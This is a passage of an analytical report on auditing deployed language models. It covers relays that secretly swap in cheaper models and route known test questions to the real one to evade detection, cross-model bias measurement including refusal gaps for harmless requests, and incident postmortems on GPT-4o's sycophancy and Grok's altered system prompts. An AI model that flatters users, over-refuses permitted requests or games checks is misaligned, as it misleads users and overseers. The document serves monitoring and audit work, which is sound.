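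The reported error rates also conflict. Zhang and colleagues checked LLMmap on three endpoints that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute, and found a false alarm rate of 3%. Fang and colleagues got 5 false alarms in 16 trials under ordinary conditions and 19 in 30 with changed prompts and settings. Resellers often add their own prompts, so the higher rates may be closer to what happens in practice, and the 46% is best read as the share of endpoints that need an explanation.

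#### The 2026 audit of 20 relays

In an audit published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at 20 relays. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss. They asked each question five times and compared each relay's share of correct answers with the official API's. In the worst result, Opus 5 answered 40.9% correctly through one relay, compared with 100% through the official API.

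The researchers first checked their method by mixing answers from official and cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers, the test always detected it. When GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test detected it only 4% of the time, and when Luna replaced half, 77.7% of the time. A relay could therefore send much of its traffic to a cheaper model from the same family and pass the test. These detection rates may be too high, because the researchers had used the same cheaper models to select the questions.

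A second round took place 11 to 18 days later and covered 35 of the 36 endpoints. Nine were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. At one relay, GPT-6 Astra went from matching the official API to scoring 24.8 points lower. For the same question, the relay returned some correct answers and some stating that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. This is consistent with the relay sending some requests to an older model, but the researchers couldn't confirm it.

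Other differences suggest changed instructions. One relay's Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, compared with one refusal from the official API, but its accuracy was normal when refusals were excluded. Three relays each reported about 4,400 input tokens for a question that the official API counted as 36. In each case, exactly 4,224 of the tokens were cached, meaning that the provider had stored them for reuse. A long hidden system prompt would explain the excess and could also change the answers, but false token counts would produce the same bill. The identical cached counts suggest that the three relays may share software or a supplier, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence.

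#### Price as a warning sign

In the first round, Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference is suggestive but not significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.07$). Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers of Claude Opus 4.6 on seven platforms and flagged five of the cheap tiers and one of the expensive ones. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints. A low price is a reason to test an endpoint, but expensive endpoints need testing too.

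### What it would take to verify a model's identity

Even a fairly accurate test can wrongly flag many hosts if most hosts are honest. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers and tested 165 models for less than $35. With about 120 requests per check, its equal error rate was 10.6%, meaning that it could be set to flag 10.6% of honest hosts and miss 10.6% of substitutions. If 10 out of 100 hosts substitute a model, such a test would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the 90 honest ones. More than half of the flagged hosts would be honest, so a customer needs a second, different test before accusing a host.

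Dishonest hosts can also make detection harder by substituting another model for only a small share of requests. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, two rounds of testing detected a cheap substitute 95% of the time only once it answered between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes of a similar class, the range was 22% to 55%. A host that recognises test questions can send those to the real model and everything else to the substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

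Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software-only method could reliably verify which model a host is running if the host is determined to hide it. Logprobs give the strongest evidence where hosts return them, but the customer needs the original weights to calculate the correct values.

Alternatively, the host can prove what it runs by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement about the software and weights loaded into it. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one GPU. Output fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by about 15% with a single request.

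This approach requires the host's cooperation, and the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the host. The signed statement also covers only what the host includes in it. If it covers the weights but not the system prompt or reasoning limit, a host could prove it runs the right model and still return answers as poor as those from the three Gemini resellers.

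## What can comparison with other models reveal about systematic bias?

Even when a host can prove that it runs exactly the model it advertises, that model may treat some subjects unfairly. If the model has done so since its release, comparing it with its own past behaviour won't reveal the bias, because the bias is part of the baseline. For example, a model that has refused 12% of requests to criticise government A and 2% of requests to criticise government B ever since the operator began recording would show no drift.

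Comparing the two rates shows the ten-point gap but not its cause. Users who write about A may more often ask for insults or threats, which the model would refuse whichever government they targeted. Giving the same requests to other models helps show how much of the gap comes from the requests.

### Matched prompts and the difference of differences

The operator writes pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, such as a request for a satirical poem about government A and the same request about government B. It sends each prompt several times to the target model and to reference models from different developers, with the same system prompt and settings. People or a judge model then label the answers with the source model's name hidden.

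If $r$ is a refusal rate, $T$ the target and $R$ the average of the references, the relative bias is

$$\Delta = (r_{T,A} - r_{T,B}) - (r_{R,A} - r_{R,B})$$

This is the same subtraction as with a frozen reference model, except that it compares two subjects instead of two periods. If the references refuse 3% of requests about either government, the result is $(12 - 2) - (3 - 3) = 10$ points. If they refuse 9% of requests about A and 3% about B, the result is $(12 - 2) - (9 - 3) = 4$ points.

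The subtraction also removes some scoring errors. If the judge overstates one model's refusal rate by 3 points on every subject, the error cancels when that model's rates are compared between subjects. If it overstates the refusal rate for government A by 3 points with every model, the error cancels when the models are compared. Only an error specific to the target's answers about A remains.

The result combines the noise of four separate rates. If each rate is based on 500 independent answers, the 95% interval for the 10-point result runs from about 6 to 14 points. For the 4-point result, it runs from just below 0 to about 8 points, so that result could still be due to chance.

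Differences in percentage points can also mislead when the models' overall refusal rates are far apart. Suppose the target refuses 50% for A and 40% for B, while the references refuse 6% and 1%. The target has the larger gap in percentage points, 10 against 5. But the references' odds of refusing are 6.3 times as high for A as for B, while the target's are only 1.5 times as high. An operator should therefore report all four rates along with the difference.

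### Criticism of ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) uses much of this design. In March 2026 the Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six developers. The requests concerned five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board named four leaders or institutions in each jurisdiction and repeated every request five times. It sent all requests in English from Australia.

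A classifier sorted the 13,524 answers into refusals and compliance. It agreed with human reviewers, who had not seen its decisions, on 97% of a separate sample of 390 answers. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. For yes-or-no opinions, the rate was 41% in both groups. For material that justified or depicted violence, it was 92% for the restrictive jurisdictions and 94% for the permissive ones.

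The Board's text gives both rates for eight of the ten models. These are the figures for flyers and poems.

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
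| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Measured relative bias depends heavily on the choice of reference models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a relative bias of about 43 points compared with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, but about 15 compared with Llama, Gemini 3 Pro and the two DeepSeek models. With all seven as references, its relative bias is 27 points after subtracting their average gap and 17 after subtracting their median gap. An operator should therefore choose the references before seeing the results, and show the comparison with each one.

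The Board's separate table on Taiwan conflicts with its text. For example, the table shows refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing according to the text. Swapping the labels of the Gemini and DeepSeek rows, and those of the two GPT rows, makes the numbers match the text, so the table is probably mislabelled.

The Claude results are consistent, and they make the result harder to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of these requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Taiwan protects political speech, so a tendency to follow local speech laws would not produce this. Changing the government named in the prompt also changes how famous the leader is, how much danger protesters face and how much text about the country is in the training data, so the Oversight Board leaves the cause open. The Board discloses that it is funded by a trust that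 Meta paid into, and states that Meta had no role in the research.

### Political slant, as the developers measure it

In autumn 2025 two developers published tests of political bias in their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers of four OpenAI models, including its own, from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It graded them on five faults, such as one-sided coverage and political opinions presented as the model's own. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier GPT-4o and o3. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

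The test included no model from another developer. If all OpenAI's models share a slant, the grader may score it as neutral, and comparing versions, much like comparing a model with its own baseline, shows only whether the slant has changed. OpenAI also wrote reference answers that follow its published rules, and even these did not score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret without their score for comparison.

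OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in 200 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also tests other developers' models. The company sent six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair asking for similar help from opposing political positions. A model scores well on "even-handedness" if its two answers to a pair are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

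| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Claude's system prompt instructed it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the scores, so the five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may reflect the instructions as well as the models.

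Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as those of its competitors. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of the pairs. Their even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86 across models. Self-favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain Llama's low score, but models a few points apart could still change places with a different grader. Anthropic describes the top four as similar.

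### Twelve models and conflicting values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for systematic differences other than political slant by writing requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The model has to choose between following the instruction and being accurate.

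The researchers generated over 410,000 such requests and gave them to five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A judge model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for). Disagreement on a request $x$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores $r_i^v$, taken for whichever of the two values divides the models more:

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v\big)$$

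If six models score 1 and six score 4, the disagreement is 1.5, which is the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. After they removed near-duplicates, more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most models. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency.

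High disagreement between models was a good indicator of where OpenAI's written rules for its models are unclear. All five OpenAI models broke the rules on 0.7% of requests where they disagreed little, and on 9.7% where they disagreed most. Three judge models decided by majority vote what counted as a breach, but they often disagreed too. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, objected to 48.1% of the answers, while another, o3, objected to 35.5%.

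The study also counted outliers, answers that differed by at least 4 points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. In one example, GPT-4.1 told an undecided voter to choose Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, while most models named nobody. An outlier can also be a cautious answer, as when three Claude models declined to write a simple sorting function for a student's assignment and offered to explain the solution instead.

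The outlier rule can't detect a habit that a whole family of models shares. If all five Claude models give the same unusual answer, each differs from at most seven others, so none of them counts as an outlier. The rule fails when as few as four models share the habit. An operator can avoid this by using one reference model from each developer.

### Finding differences that nobody listed in advance

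A matched-prompt test covers only the differences that its author thought of. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, have a language model suggest what to measure. They define a "vibe" as a scale on which two answers can differ, such as formal to friendly, and their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes scales.
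2. Two judge models compare the answers to other prompts on each scale. A prompt scores 1 if model A ranks higher, −1 if model B does, and 0 for a tie. Each judge sees the answers in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.
3. The system discards scales on which the judges barely agree (a kappa below 0.2) or which hardly separate the models (an average score below 0.05).
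4. A simple classifier uses the remaining scores to guess which model wrote each answer. GPT-4o then looks for new scales in the cases that the classifier got wrong.

If model A ranks higher on 40 of 100 prompts and lower on 25, the average score is 0.15. The cut-off of 0.05 is lenient. A split of 30 to 25 would reach it, and two identical models would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

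In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4, the system found Llama friendlier, funnier and more willing to say controversial things. Using its scales, the system could tell which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a problem for blind scoring, because a judge that never sees a model's name may still recognise its style. The problem applies to this comparison too, because one of the two judges was Llama 3 70B.

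Dunlap and colleagues also checked their method against a study in which 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. It found most of the differences people noticed, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts and that it kept to the literal question. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o missed these because they are weaknesses of GPT models in general.

Later work puts more effort into validation. A model that reads thousands of answers can always find some pattern, so the pattern has to hold on prompts that weren't used to find it. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), one model typically reads 20 pairs of answers to similar prompts and describes a difference between them. Another model then receives this description and a single answer to a new prompt, without being told which model wrote the answer,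 and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits each side of the described difference. The AUC of these ratings measures how reliably the description separates the two models. Repeating the test on other groups of prompts shows whether the difference is general or limited to one subject.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ways of generating the descriptions and finds the simpler one competitive. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups the recurring ones. The other method passes both models' answers through a third model. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the third model's internal activity into interpretable features, to find features that one model's answers trigger more often. Both methods start from 1,000 real user prompts, with another 500 for validation.

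*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds single words in context that one model generates more easily than another, such as "were" in "if you were". This reveals differences in fluency that an average over a whole collection would hide, but it reveals little about attitudes.

General collections of prompts contain few requests about any particular government or brand, so these methods can easily miss a bias as narrow as the one in the opening example. They are better suited to finding broad tendencies than to testing for a bias that someone already suspects, which is where matched prompts are useful.

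### Why agreement is not neutrality

All these comparisons treat what the models have in common as normal. Suppose a model's gap between two subjects consists of an effect of the requests themselves ($e$), a bias that all models share ($s$) and a bias of its own ($b$). Then

$$(e + s + b_T) - (e + s + b_R) = b_T - b_R$$

The comparison removes any shared bias along with the effect of the requests. The references' 6-point gap in the opening example could have been a legitimate difference or a bias common to every model in the test.

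Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when company and architecture differed, so using the best available models as references may make shared errors harder to detect.

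A standard formula shows how much independent evidence is lost. If the errors of $n$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the average of their results is only as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Five references with a correlation of 0.5 count for about 1.7. The same applies to panels of judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*, which by this formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

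Shared errors also make judge models too generous. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. More accurate models lost points because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. Agreement between two graders, such as the 92% in Anthropic's test, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

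Models can make the same political errors because they share training data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with American ones. Its parent agency, NIST, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US reference models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers to one set of questions.

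CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since testing DeepSeek V3.1, so the 26% can't be compared with that model's 12%. On the expanded set, Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528.

*State media control influences large language models*, a study in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), found that American models, like Kimi, answer more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The 19-point gap between Kimi's two languages therefore does not measure a bias peculiar to Kimi. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, a Fortune article, reports that the Chinese answer was the more favourable of the two 68.8% of the time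 for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

Those models are old, but Waight and colleagues replicated the result with the newest models available at publication. They trace it to text that the Chinese state scripts or selects. In a large open collection of training data, 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped heavily with such text, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

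To test whether such text can change a model, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 state-scripted articles. It then answered more favourably to China than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect. Outside researchers cannot run this experiment on companies' commercial models, and Chinese text may be more favourable to China for other reasons. Even so, an American model is doubtful as a neutral standard for questions about China, particularly in Chinese.

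### When a difference counts as a bias

A model may also differ from the others because its developer wants it to. Anthropic trains Claude not to take sides on subjects such as abortion and gun control, while xAI states that it aims to "maximize" user control. In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast almost never declined to give a political opinion, while the Claude models often declined. The comparison measures this difference accurately, but an operator needs a standard from outside the comparison to judge which policy is better.

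Users' views could serve as the standard for judging bias. Harrison (2025), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models. Agreement between opposing groups is stronger evidence of bias than complaints from one side. But this standard, like others, is imperfect, because people can perceive a slant in an accurate answer and may not notice one they share.

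| Work | Standard | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Equal help for both sides | Equal support for a sound claim and an unfounded one |
| OpenAI | The company's own rules for its models | A slant that the rules allow |
| Oversight Board | International human rights law | Weak criticism of one government and sharp criticism of another |
| CAISI | Agreement with CCP talking points | Misleading claims by other governments |
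| Harrison | Users' perception | A slant that users share |

The same result can pass one standard and fail another. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests for political criticism about permissive jurisdictions and 24% about restrictive ones, so it almost perfectly met a standard of equal treatment. But the Board reads human rights law as giving political criticism strong protection, and by that standard refusing nearly a quarter of such requests is a problem in either group.

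A written standard can reveal a fault that comparison between models would miss, though it may not settle whether the behaviour is a bias. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues describe a case in which all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Because all five refused, looking for disagreement between them would have missed the case. The refusal breaches OpenAI's rule that its models present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, but OpenAI's rules also require factual accuracy, which supports refusing. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority before an operator can call the refusal a bias.

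## What did monitoring catch and miss in real incidents?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each had to explain publicly why a deployed model began to behave differently. Their explanations give dates and name some of the measures the companies were watching, but leave out the underlying data. We can therefore only infer from the published facts which baseline would have exposed a fault sooner.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

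On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic: the model flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It praised virtually any idea and supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

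OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the checks before release. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of personality and of skills such as coding, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly mention sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

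The A/B test's weakness was that it counted the same kind of user rating, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that the update had added as a training signal. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it in such a test, whether its answers are better or only more flattering. OpenAI acknowledges that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

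After the release, OpenAI watched usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The expert testers had given the first warning before release. OpenAI doesn't say how much user complaints contributed to the later detection and how much its internal signals did.

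Comparing the new version of GPT-4o with the previous one could probably have shown the increase in sycophancy before release, though this is an inference. OpenAI would have needed a set of prompts containing bad plans and false claims, and a score for how often each version endorsed them. If the old version endorsed 10% and the new one 20%, about 200 answers from each would be enough to detect the difference with the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. Collecting 200 answers is easy. It is harder to think of measuring sycophancy, but the testers' vague complaint about tone was a useful lead.

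OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let concerns about personality or reliability block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

Four months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models were getting worse answers, although nobody had retrained the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

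| Fault | Model | Start | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Out-of-place characters in answers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August | 3 |
| Out-of-place characters in answers | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest token sometimes lost | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9–10 |
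| Likeliest token sometimes lost | Opus 3 (suspected) | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17–18 |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

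In the third, a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A December 2024 patch had hidden this fault until engineers removed the patch, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and even depended on whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

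Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Reports then rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. At the time it relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and "canary" releases, in which a small group receives a change first.

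Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still be correct. Averaging over all requests may also have hidden the faults. If the wrong server lowered the average quality score of an affected answer by 20 points, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall average would fall by only 0.16 points, which no ordinary benchmark could detect. With 16% affected, it would fall by 3.2 points, still less than the 4.7-point spread that Verne saw between runs of an unchanged model.

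Misrouting could be much worse for individual users than it was on average. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The requests were not independent, because the system tended to keep a conversation on the server where it had started. Some people therefore got a series of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

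Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those users did not submit as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the failures they were trying to reproduce.

A baseline for the share of answers containing an alphabet that appears nowhere in the conversation could have exposed the second fault quickly, because that share should be close to zero outside translation and language lessons. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. For the first fault, comparing groups of servers would have been better.

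Customers could also have used Amazon Bedrock as a reference, by sending the same probes there and to Anthropic's own API. Bedrock's copy of the model was mostly healthy, since misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. But of 100 probes sent to Anthropic's API, about 16 would have been misrouted in the worst hour and fewer than one at the initial rate, so the comparison would probably have missed the fault in early August. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can be affected by routing errors that a separate test server would never produce.

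### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were in the harness. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, none of them affected customers who used the models through the API. The table shows when each change was active.

| Dates in 2026 | Change in force |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default reasoning effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default reasoning effort, and loss of earlier reasoning after an idle hour |
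| 7–9 April | Loss of earlier reasoning after an idle hour |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–19 April | Length limit in the system prompt |

The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Anthropic knew about this loss but wrongly assumed that users would accept it. It announced the change inside the product, and users could reverse it, but most kept the default. Complaints that Claude Code felt less intelligent eventually led Anthropic to restore the old setting.

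The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the error hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

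Idle sessions are routine for some people, though Anthropic describes them as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 of them open as he wrote. An operator that tests only fresh conversations would miss these sessions.

The third change was a prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the number of test items or repeats, so the precision of this figure is unknown. Chance is a less likely explanation because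 both models showed the same drop, but running more evaluations also makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance.

The complaints looked like ordinary variation because users reported different symptoms that came and went at different times. A user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Someone who kept the default and often returned to old sessions would have had two problems at once in late March.

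#### One customer's own baseline

Some customers kept better records than the public debate suggests. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. Claude itself wrote up the analysis from the logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo.

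| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

All three measures suggest that the agent had begun to edit code without reading it first. The analysis attributes this to the model reasoning less. Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning text in March, so the analysis estimates its length from the length of an attached signature. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 when the reasoning was visible.

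The agent made 21.8 reads per edit in the week of 26 January and 6.3 a week later, so most of the fall happened within the supposedly good period, which weakens the baseline. Another large fall came in mid-February, more than two weeks before Anthropic's first listed change. The customer also ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February but five to ten or more in early March, across more projects, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. The logs therefore show that the agent worked differently, but a new model or a new mix of tasks could explain part of the difference.

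Another count in the same analysis is less informative. A script that searched for phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But its author had added each phrase after a particular failure, so the list was fitted to the bad period.

A provider can investigate such cases more directly. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, read five transcripts from a user who had complained. Every request in the logs used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The turns where the model invented facts contained no reasoning, while turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Anthropic did not include this feature among the three causes it later listed, so the published explanation may be incomplete.

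We infer that the most useful baseline for Claude Code would have been the number of reasoning tokens per turn, recorded separately for each effort setting and for sessions that had been idle. The API was unaffected, so it could have served as a control. A customer who ran the same tasks with the same model in another harness could have learned whether the fault was in the model or in Claude Code.

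Anthropic now promises to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, to test the effect of individual lines, and to have more of its staff use the public version. These measures address the third change well. Catching the second would still require tests that leave a session idle for an hour. However, Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer could identify the error when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

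### Grok's altered instructions, 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers posts in public on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI engineering lead said that an employee had instructed it to ignore sources accusing either man of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change as soon as users began to point it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

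In the early hours of 14 May, another change to the system prompt made Grok write about "white genocide" in South Africa. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users found these statements in answers to unrelated questions and that the problem ended after a few hours. The Decoder notes that xAI called the change unauthorised, as it had the February change. xAI did not explain how the change had at first gone unnoticed.

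xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes, acknowledged that someone had got around the review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its system prompts, to add checks on employees' changes, and to set up a round-the-clock team for faults that its automated systems miss. It did not name the behaviours that those systems measured.

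Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that accidentally restored outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. If the round-the-clock team was already working, it did not prevent this long delay.

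A second possible cause was a change to the public prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had told Grok there not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. To separate the two effects, xAI would have to test each change alone, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. Outsiders could read the new line because xAI published the prompt, but the outdated instructions apparently entered by another route, so the published text did not include everything the model received.

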